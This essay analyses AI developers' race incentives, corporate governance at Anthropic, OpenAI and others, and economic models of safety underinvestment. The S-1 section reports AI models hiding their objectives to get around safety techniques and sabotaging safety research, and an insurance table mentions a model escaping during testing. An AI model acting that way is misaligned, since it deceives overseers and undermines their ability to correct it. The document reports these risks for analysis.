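The filing also bears on the second sense of full autonomy. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, which means the company believes it needs an automated AI researcher to stay in business.

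### What Anthropic warned its investors about

Companies that sell shares in the United States must tell buyers what could go badly wrong. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its filing to these risks. The company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. If a model pursued aims its developers did not intend, it could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in later models. Anthropic added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by hiding their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure the problem.

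It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. As with the three bakers, the financial risk is shared. Anthropic can lose at most what it owns, and other people bear any damage beyond that.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. This is partly because such filings are meant to protect people who buy shares. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Risk warnings are a poor guide to what executives privately believe, because lawyers include them to make the company harder to sue. But a company can face penalties for misleading investors, so Anthropic's admission that it relies on AI for its safety research deserves more weight than the same statement in a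 blog post.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's leaders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists three things they must consider: shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

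In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Gadinis says Musk offered so much more than Twitter was worth that its directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they thought him unfit to run it. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the public.

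The duty protects directors who choose caution but does little to make them choose it. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over the balance the directors strike, and in a listed company they must own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by an AI model could not sue on this ground. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

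The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the stronger safeguard. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes how the trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic must also warn them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. On paper, the trust could install a board that replaces the chief executive.

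The trust has three weaknesses. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), so they act mainly through the directors they pick. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He also sees the trustees as experts in good governance more than in AI safety. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the trust, and Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank.

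The seven founders control most of what the trust does not. One special share gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including elections for the other three board seats, however many shares Anthropic sells later. If most of the founders can't agree, those votes generally follow the votes of ordinary shareholders. Once most founders have left, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes as a traditional defence against hostile takeovers.

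Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot vote to make Anthropic move faster. They can still sell their shares, which would lower the value of employees' stock and make further fundraising harder. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the IPO that some investors might pay less for a public benefit corporation. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, gave governance the widest range of possible scores on its Anthropic scorecard.

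This leaves open who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), says the filing does not seem to require management to defer to the board on such questions. He calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trust can punish a reckless release afterwards, but it may not have the chance to prevent one.

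In one clear case, Anthropic's leaders gave up business to limit how a customer could use its models. They refused to allow the American military every lawful use of Claude, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic has not yet given up a lead over its rivals, which would probably be a much larger sacrifice. The dispute also showed that a government can push a developer toward fewer restrictions as well as more.

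### OpenAI's foundation and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and later added a business to pay for computing power. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26 percent of it. Microsoft held about 27 percent after the change. In November 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected annual revenue of a little over $20 billion. Relative to sales, these commitments created even more pressure to grow than Anthropic took on a year later.

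The foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. It can appoint and remove every director of the business, under an agreement with California's attorney general that Stokel-Walker describes. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends meetings of the business's board without a vote.

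Most of the other safeguards depend on people with competing responsibilities. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, says it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Normally, an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee has to intervene against a decision the chief executive has already made.

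OpenAI's board tried to use its power once, when it fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to remove him, but it could not run the company without the staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Investors also pressed for his return, and he was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a worry about safety, had led to the firing.

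Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, tried to restrain it through the courts. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of abandoning the promise to run it as a nonprofit for the public's benefit. *Musk v. Altman* ended in May 2026 with the restructuring intact, and its end removed a serious threat to OpenAI's plans to raise money. The case concerned promises to a former donor who now owned a competitor, so it could not show whether the foundation would block a profitable release. It also gave the public no new way to make the foundation do so.

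The attorneys general of California and Delaware still hold OpenAI to the terms on which they allowed its restructuring. But if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked to loosen those terms.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta can be patient because they don't need AI sales to survive. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion in 2025 and Meta about $200 billion, mostly from advertising. They are more worried about losing the customers they have. If people ask a rival's agent to find a hotel, they see fewer of Google's ads, and Google loses money even if its own models are excellent. Both companies therefore have reason to keep up with the leaders, but less reason to take big risks to pass them.

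Their AI laboratories also answer to the parent company. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would limit Google's control. Google ended those talks in 2021. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, can argue for caution, but Alphabet's management and its two controlling founders can overrule him.

Zuckerberg holds about 61 percent of the votes at Meta. He said in 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly. In October 2026 Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to pay for AI, according to a headline carried by KSL. The new shareholders would have little say over how he spends the money.

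Musk has similar control of xAI through SpaceX. He founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, and the company dropped that status the following year. xAI has no trust or foundation that could remove him. The main restraints on both Musk and Zuckerberg are regulators, courts, lenders and the researchers they need to keep.

A founder who controls the company could slow down over the shareholders' objections, which the head of an ordinary company could not. But this arrangement depends on one person's judgement, and nobody else can correct that person's mistakes in time.

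### Why publishing a model can pay

Giving away a model that was very expensive to train makes sense for several Chinese developers, because they make money from something else or lack the means to sell the model.

Alibaba rents out computing power, and a popular free model brings customers to its cloud. Publishing the model also helps with the shortage of advanced chips, since other people run it on their own hardware. Many foreign companies that would not send their data to a server in China will run a Chinese model on their own machines. Zuckerberg gave another reason for publishing in 2024, when Meta still published its best models. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system. A free alternative also weakens any company that charges for access.

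Liang has described different motives at DeepSeek. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model secret gives only a brief advantage, and that publishing its work earns a company respect and attracts talented people. DeepSeek was small then and funded by his hedge fund, so it was easier for him to take this position. A developer with large debts might find the argument less persuasive.

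The Chinese government can overrule any of these companies. Developers must register public chatbots with the authorities, who check them mainly for political content and security. But the 2023 rules do not cover models that a company uses only for its own research, so they would not apply to an automated AI researcher working inside a company.

The developer gets most of the benefits of publishing a model, while everyone bears the risk that somebody turns it into an ownerless AI. Kreps also warns that competition from less restricted Chinese models could lead American companies to loosen their safeguards.

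### Five motives for going first

**Revenue** mainly encourages developers to build agents that work unattended, because customers pay for finished work. It matters most to Anthropic and OpenAI, which have promised to spend money they haven't earned yet. It explains the founders' behaviour less well. Anthropic's seven founders have committed to give away 80 percent of their wealth, so they are probably not hurrying mainly to get rich.

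**The gain from leading** is mostly the chance that automated research turns a small lead into a large one. A company can gain this advantage through internal use alone, before selling anything. That would explain why Zuckerberg is willing to risk such huge sums without a product to match, and why Anthropic tells investors that it must automate AI research or lose. Of the motives for being first, this one depends most on an uncertain forecast, since a shortage of chips could keep the lead small.

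**Status and talent** reinforce each other. Good researchers want to work with the best models and colleagues, so a developer that falls behind may lose the people it needs to catch up. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. This competition gives staff a lot of power, which OpenAI's employees used when they revolted to bring back their chief executive. Employees could also use it to demand caution. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety.

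**National rivalry** gives companies a reason to hurry that governments find hard to dismiss. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that declining to build the technology deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. The Chinese government set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Liang has said that China cannot remain a follower forever. American companies also gain from the rivalry argument because it helps them resist regulation and win contracts. Their interest doesn't make the argument false, but it is a reason to check how close Chinese developers are. They have recently been several months behind.

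**The belief that a rival would do it worse** may be the hardest motive to remove, because well-meaning people sincerely hold it. The best evidence is private messages that the lawsuit made public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Two years later, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever told Musk they feared that his plan for OpenAI would give him absolute control of an extremely powerful AI. In March 2023 Musk registered xAI and signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause their largest projects for six months.

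Even if all of these people were right about the others' faults, each new laboratory gave the existing ones another rival to worry about. OpenAI foresaw this problem in its 2018 charter and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with similar values that came close to building highly capable AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise takes effect only if OpenAI's leaders decide that a rival is ahead and trustworthy, and they have strong reasons to decide otherwise.

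Whether a company would accept a common rule depends on its strongest motive. A company that mainly wants revenue could accept a rule that slowed its competitors equally. One worried about China would want the rule to cover China too. Leaders who think their rivals are reckless would need a way to check that those rivals were obeying it.

### The case for a careful leader

Anthropic's answer to this is what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a careful company builds models as good as anyone's, succeeds commercially, and so makes AI companies compete on safety.

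The idea works best if the company is at or near the front. Rivals can say that a lagging company has nothing to lose by adopting a safety measure, but they can no longer call the measure impractical once a leader has adopted it and kept its customers. Customers start to ask for it, researchers prefer to work where it is standard, and lawmakers can require it knowing that at least one company already complies. A leading company can also do safety research on the strongest models, which outsiders may be unable to study. Amodei argues that researchers can learn a lot about today's risks from current models and would have learned little from weaker ones.

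There is some evidence that standards spread this way. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's example wasn't the only influence, because the British government was also pressing developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Publishing a policy is also a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so developers may be less willing to copy a rival's delay.

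The main objection is that Anthropic, however careful, gives its rivals a reason to hurry. It takes customers and staff from OpenAI and Google, and its growth shows investors how much money there is to make. Anthropic also needs ever more money to stay at the front, which led it to promise $895 billion. Some critics go further and think safety talk mostly serves the business, but the objection holds even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere.

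Amodei's own essay partly supports it. After years of trying to lead by example, he writes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. Anthropic has committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but it proposes to limit the rate of progress only together with other companies. Mowshowitz found the same division in the filing. Anthropic will set an example where it can do so without giving up too much, but it won't slow down by itself.

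Anthropic's defenders can reply that staying out would not have stopped the race. Google and OpenAI were already competing when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, and most of the same researchers and money would probably have gone to less careful companies. A leading company also has more influence when it asks for a common rule, because it would be giving something up itself. The first argument is stronger now than in the early years, when there were only two or three competitors, because removing one now would make little difference to the rest.

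The three bakers help show that the disagreement depends on whether others copy a safer newcomer. Each baker has skipped the electrician's check and adds 3 percentage points to the building's risk of fire, for a total of 9. A fourth baker moves in and pays for a quick inspection, and so adds only 1 point. If nobody copies the inspection, the building's risk rises to 10 percent. If one of the others copies it, the risk falls to 8 percent, which is lower than before the fourth baker arrived.

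But suppose the extra competition makes the careless bakers hurry, so that each now adds 4 points instead of 3. With one imitator, the total is 10 percent, which is worse than before the fourth baker arrived, but with two it is 7 percent. Whether a careful newcomer helps depends on how many rivals copy its precautions and how much it speeds up the rest. Nobody has measured either effect for Anthropic. Rivals are also more likely to copy precautions that take little time, and the precautions that matter most for an automated AI researcher may be slow.

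## Why rivals spend too little on safety: the economic models

Unlike the three bakers, who could only pay for the check or skip it, an AI developer can choose any level of care. Its best choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Economists study such choices with game theory. They list each competitor's options and what it would gain or lose, then look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice.

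In most models of AI races, rivals end up with less safety than they would choose together. The models differ on whether having more rivals makes this worse, and whether a bigger potential catastrophe would make them more careful.

### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest models. Each team has some capability and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

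A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds and nothing if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly improves its chance of winning. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when these two effects balance, at

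safety level = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, and μ is how widely capability varies among them. When μ is large, skill decides the race and there is little to gain from cutting corners.

With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are. But a team with a one in five chance of winning loses less by making its own AI dangerous, because that AI will probably never be the first. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety and five choose 0.4.

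Information makes the race more dangerous, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity. A team with a narrow lead has to cut corners on safety, because otherwise the runner-up could overtake it by doing so. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster when the teams know nothing, 33 percent when each knows only its own capability, and 42 percent when both know everything.

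In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the ignorant case, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now see their rivals' test scores within days of each release. By the model's logic, a close race between OpenAI and Anthropic is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, and published scores add to the danger if they show the leader how small its lead is.

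More teams bring more risk, except that adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only the weak teams take big risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. With a μ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. This happens only where skill matters so much that the race was already fairly safe.

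The model also assumes that the race ends when the first AI is built, so only the winner's precautions matter. This fits a contest to build the first automated AI researcher, if the winner then pulls far ahead, but it poorly describes companies that all keep selling and improving their AI systems, any one of which could cause an accident.

### The most reckless developer sets the level

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models several developers who all end up with a product. Each decides how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger and improve the developer's chance of winning, or its share of the market. If any developer loosens its restrictions past a certain limit, the technology causes a catastrophe for everyone. Nobody knows where the limit is, but it is the same for all developers, so the risk depends only on the one with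 the loosest restrictions.

If the risk depends only on the developer that gives its AI the most freedom, all the developers end up equally loose. Suppose one gives its AI 60 units of freedom and another gives 50. The stricter developer loses customers by staying at 50, but its caution makes nobody safer because the other developer's 60 already determines the risk. It can therefore move up to 60 and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger.

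Going past the shared level, by contrast, raises the risk for everyone, including the developer that does it. The developer that most wants to win will accept that risk first. If it moves to 65, the others follow for the same reason as before. The level stops rising only when this developer no longer wants to go further, so the others' caution doesn't affect the outcome.

Polborn expresses this as a condition that any stable level of restraint has to meet:

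((N − 1) / N²) × α × π / (1 + π/N) ≤ survival elasticity

The left side is the temptation to loosen a little more.

- N is the number of developers.
- α is how strongly the contest favors the strongest AI. At an α of 10, a developer that loosens its restrictions by 1 percent improves its odds against a rival by about 10 percent.
- π is what winning is worth to the most eager developer, on a scale where losing safely is 0 and a catastrophe is −1.

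The right side represents the danger. Survival elasticity is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when restrictions loosen by 1 percent. If loosening restrictions by 1 percent lowers the chance of survival from 60 percent to 58.8 percent, a relative fall of 2 percent, the elasticity is 2.

Polborn illustrates π with Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, whose colleagues feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any risk of ending humanity, which corresponds to a π of 0. He later went ahead after the risk was calculated to be slightly under three in a million.

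Even developers who fear a catastrophe ten times as much as they want to win (π = 0.1) can accept a large risk of one. With an α of 10, the left side is about 0.24 for two rivals, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. If the risk rises in proportion to the freedom developers give their AIs, two rivals settle at a 19 percent chance of catastrophe, three at 18 percent and five at 14 percent. If the contest is more decisive, with an α of 30, two rivals accept a 42 percent chance.

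A single developer would take no risk, since N − 1 would be zero. This is partly because Polborn assumes a stronger AI is useful only for beating a rival. A real monopolist would still want a better product to sell.

These figures describe the safest outcome that could last. An outcome in which every developer drops all restrictions could always last too, because no developer could then make the world safer by restoring only its own. Like earlier work, Polborn treats the safest outcome as the one developers would naturally settle on, and shows that they would reach it if they moved one after another. Developers who distrust each other might not reach it.

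### One budget for speed and safety

Restraint uses no resources directly in Polborn's model, but real safety work competes with speed for chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between the two. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and spending on safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe if it does. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be dangerous.

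They also find that beyond a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though the expected value of winning is negative. Suppose the winner earns $100 billion if its AI is safe, and a catastrophe would cost every firm $300 billion. At a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, the expected value of winning is $80 billion minus $60 billion, or $20 billion. At 40 percent, it is $60 billion minus $120 billion, a loss of $60 billion. The break-even risk is 25 percent, and the critical number is reached when enough firms are racing to push the risk above that level.

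Even at that point, a firm does better to stay in the race if a rival will carry on without it. If it quits and the rival continues at the same 40 percent risk, it still expects to lose $120 billion and gives up its chance of the prize. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, says in a summary published by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that firms would keep racing "because other firms are racing". According to the summary, this may be why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology.

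The critical number also determines how extra money or chips affect safety. More resources per firm always make AI arrive sooner. They also make it safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, because each firm can do more safety work while still racing, but more dangerous if it is above. A government that limited every company's chips could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded race but increase it in a race with few firms. Nobody has measured whether the real industry is above or below the critical number, so the result is more useful as a warning against simple rules than as a guide to setting one.

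*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper computing lowers safety if stronger systems take enough extra effort to make safe. But a large enough subsidy to a single developer can raise safety to any level the government wants, because that developer can win the race and still pay for precautions. It resembles the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which can take more care when its lead is wide. The government would have to pick the right company and be sure that it used the subsidy for safety rather than to get further ahead.

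Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider another kind of help, a public project that puts safety before speed. Such a project might win the race, and it could also lead private firms to be more careful. UChicago Harris says that Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea. A public developer is a better candidate for the careful newcomer than a private one, because it doesn't need to satisfy investors to stay in business. But it would have to be close to the front of the race to change other developers' behavior, and staying there is very expensive.

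### When more rivals make the race safer

In Polborn's own model, risk is highest with two rivals, but in Polborn's later model with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, it grows with every added firm. The results differ because the models make different assumptions.

One of these assumptions is how an extra rival affects the reward for recklessness. In Polborn's contest, a slightly stronger AI is less likely to decide the result when many others are competing, so competitors are less tempted to loosen restrictions as the field grows. In the later model, more firms means that more of the industry's limited resources go to speed, which leaves less for safety.

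The models also differ in who can cause a catastrophe. In Polborn's model, any firm can cause one whether or not it wins, so adding rivals doesn't reduce the danger a firm faces from its own recklessness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can cause one only if it wins. Each added team makes that less likely, so teams worry less about their own precautions.

Polborn's result also requires the prize for winning to be no larger than the loss from a catastrophe (π ≤ 1). Otherwise, sharing the prize among more players makes survival noticeably less valuable to each of them. If π were 5, the left side of the condition would rise from 3.6 for two rivals to 4.2 for three, and a third rival would make things worse. Polborn considers the assumption mild, since few people would play Russian roulette at even odds for any prize. That seems right if the catastrophe is extinction, but perhaps less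 so for a founder who thinks of it as a ruined industry.

An extra rival can also add danger just by existing, because each company has its own security holes and its own chances to make a mistake in training. Polborn's model omits this effect. Its limit is the same for everyone, so five equally lax developers are no more dangerous than one.

Gan gives figures for a model in which each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. In the starting scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way.

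| Racing labs | Share of computing spent on capability | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five | 95%, the most allowed | 15 | 81% |

This model assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. Each lab's share of the danger therefore shrinks as labs join, and it gives less weight to the danger its own speed adds. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each lab brings its own fixed amount of danger. Each lab's incentive to race is then greatest with three labs and falls as more join. Total risk still rises with each added lab from one to five, because there are more sources of danger.

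That last case is probably closest to the real industry, and it reconciles much of the disagreement. A sixth frontier developer might make each of the others slightly less reckless and still leave the world less safe. The percentages come from a scenario, and Gan describes them as illustrative.

Gan's model also separates two reasons why labs race: they compete for the prize, and they don't count the full danger of their own research. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If labs still competed for the prize but each counted the full danger of its research, it would fall to 33 percent. The two reasons multiply each other, so removing either greatly reduces the risk. But the contest matters less if AI is less dangerous to begin with. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, making labs count the full danger slows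 them more than removing the contest does.

Labs respond to better safety techniques by speeding up, which cancels part of the safety gain. In the same model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept to their old pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent.

### Short races and long ones

In the models so far, developers work out their best move in advance. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that they copy whatever seems to be working for others. It simulates 100 developers who compete in pairs. Some always follow safety procedures, some never do, and some start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Following the procedures slows developers down and slightly reduces their earnings in each round, while skipping them risks a disaster that wipes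 out everything they have earned.

When the race is short and the final prize is much bigger than any income along the way, the outcome depends on two comparisons. Suppose unsafe work is g times as fast as safe work.

If everyone is unsafe, they reach the prize g times as quickly but keep it only if they avoid a disaster. Everyone is better off being safe when the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/g, which is about 33 percent if unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast.

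But developers copy success. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize when paired with a safe one and half when paired with another unsafe one, for a total of one and a half prizes. A safe developer gets half a prize when paired with another safe one and nothing when paired with an unsafe one, for a total of half a prize. Safe habits therefore spread only if the risk is high enough to cancel both this threefold advantage and the extra speed. The risk must exceed 1 − 1/(3g), or 78 percent in the example.

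When the risk of disaster from cutting corners is between 33 and 78 percent, developers would all prefer a safe race but all end up cutting corners. Han and colleagues argue that regulation helps most in this range. At higher risks, fear of disaster makes developers act safely without rules. At lower risks, cutting corners produces the largest total benefit, and safety rules would only slow things down. The range stays the same when the developers share the damage from a disaster.

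The lower boundary does not carry over directly to advanced AI, because in Han and colleagues' model developers lose only their winnings in a disaster, and harm to people outside the race is left out. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent, which would put the race in the range where the model finds that rules do harm. But while a 5 percent chance of losing an investment may be worth taking for a faster product, the same reasoning does not justify a 5 percent chance of killing the customers.

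Developers have more reason to be safe in a long race. If the final prize is very far off, they depend on what they earn in each round, and a disaster or getting caught costs them that income. At a 60 percent risk of disaster, unsafe developers come to dominate if the race is short, but safe ones do if it is long. A company that expects an automated AI researcher within a year therefore has more reason to neglect safety than one that expects to sell software for decades. The long race is also much more like an ordinary business, where customers can punish a company that harms them.

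### What customers and insurers notice

Competition can increase spending on safety when customers are the ones harmed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model and several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money and reputation. The agency can reduce such accidents by training the model on more safety data.

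The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits, because much of what each gains from safety comes at the others' expense. An agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. This is the same kind of rivalry as in the race models, but here it increases safety.

The company that supplies the model may still spend too little on safety. Its safety work benefits every firm that uses the model, but the company recovers only part of that benefit in fees. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety increases spending, though a strict one could slow the adoption of AI or drive the supplier out of the market.

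Unlike the race models, Tsoy's model assumes that firms lose no useful capability when they make an AI system safer, and that there is no prize for finishing first. It also covers only smaller errors and explicitly excludes catastrophes. Its result is encouraging for unattended agents that work for paying customers, but it has little bearing on an automated AI researcher used inside a company, because it has no customers to disappoint.

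*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) classifies accidents in a way that helps show where this market pressure stops. The examples below are Trout's.

| Accident | Example | Would customers notice? | What could an insurer do? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small and frequent, harms a user | A chatbot gives faulty advice | Yes, and they can switch | Add a little to existing pressure |
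| Large and rare, harms a user | A coding agent's bug shuts down a client's systems | Yes, but often too late | Test products and vouch for the safe ones |
| Small and frequent, harms outsiders | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work | They have little reason to care | Charge more to companies with many claims |
| Large and rare, harms outsiders | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes | There may be no customer involved | Charge for the risk, which ordinary policies usually exclude |

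The law can make companies pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what they own. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's owners expect to lose only $10 billion, so they have no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the damage. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof".

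Insurance can narrow this gap by turning a distant loss into a yearly premium. A developer that handles its models carefully would pay a lower premium, so caution would save it money immediately. Insurers can also do safety research that no single company wants to pay for. American car insurers, for instance, jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Trout cites studies of environmental damage which find that companies take less care when they can't pay for the harm they cause, and that compulsory insurance can help.

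Insurance weakens a company's incentive to be safe unless the insurer checks what the company does and sets the premium accordingly, because a covered company has less to fear from an accident. A judgment-proof company also won't voluntarily buy insurance against losses it would never have to pay. Trout therefore recommends a narrow legal requirement that a few major developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialized insurer that they own together. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company didn't fund the research.

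Such an insurer would struggle to set premiums, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to base them on. It could more realistically cover survivable accidents that cost billions. Insurance covers only accidents, so it would do nothing about a person who deliberately released an ownerless AI.

### How much liability would end the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that developers' risk of dying in the catastrophe themselves does nothing to stop them from deploying. Their own exposure is therefore no substitute for making them pay for the damage. In the earlier example, the prize is $100 billion, the loss is $300 billion and the risk is 40 percent. If deploying the AI also costs $10 billion, the firm that deploys first expects to gain $60 billion, lose $120 billion and pay the $10 billion cost, for a net loss of $70 billion. The firm that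 waits expects the same $120 billion loss from its rival's AI and gains nothing, so deploying first leaves a firm $50 billion better off.

The $120 billion appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. If the catastrophe cost each firm $3 trillion, both would expect to be much worse off, but deploying first would still be $50 billion better. With these figures, a firm deploys for any prize above about $17 billion. A planner who counted both firms' losses would deploy only for a prize above about $417 billion.

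A firm that believes it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it puts the risk of catastrophe at 40 percent if it deploys and 50 percent if the other firm does. Going first then also reduces its expected loss from a $300 billion catastrophe by $30 billion, so the advantage of going first grows from $50 billion to $80 billion. This extra advantage increases with the size of the catastrophe. The developers most worried about disaster could therefore be in the greatest hurry, if each trusts itself more than the others.

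The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one firm waits, the other immediately deploys an equally dangerous AI. If waiting made the rival more likely to wait too, or gave it time to make its AI safer, the size of the catastrophe would again affect the firm's decision. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can pause together in this way. In Polborn's model, too, the shared loss restrains a developer considering going further than everyone else. Tan's result best fits the last days of a race, when each side is sure that the other is about to act.

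Tan suggests breaking the symmetry with a penalty that falls only on the firm that deploys. The firm would have to deposit the money in advance, because a real catastrophe might leave no court to collect it. Tan finds that the deposit must be twice what the catastrophe would cost each firm, or $600 billion in the example. The penalty then equals the two firms' combined losses, so neither deploys unless the prize is worth it to the two of them together.

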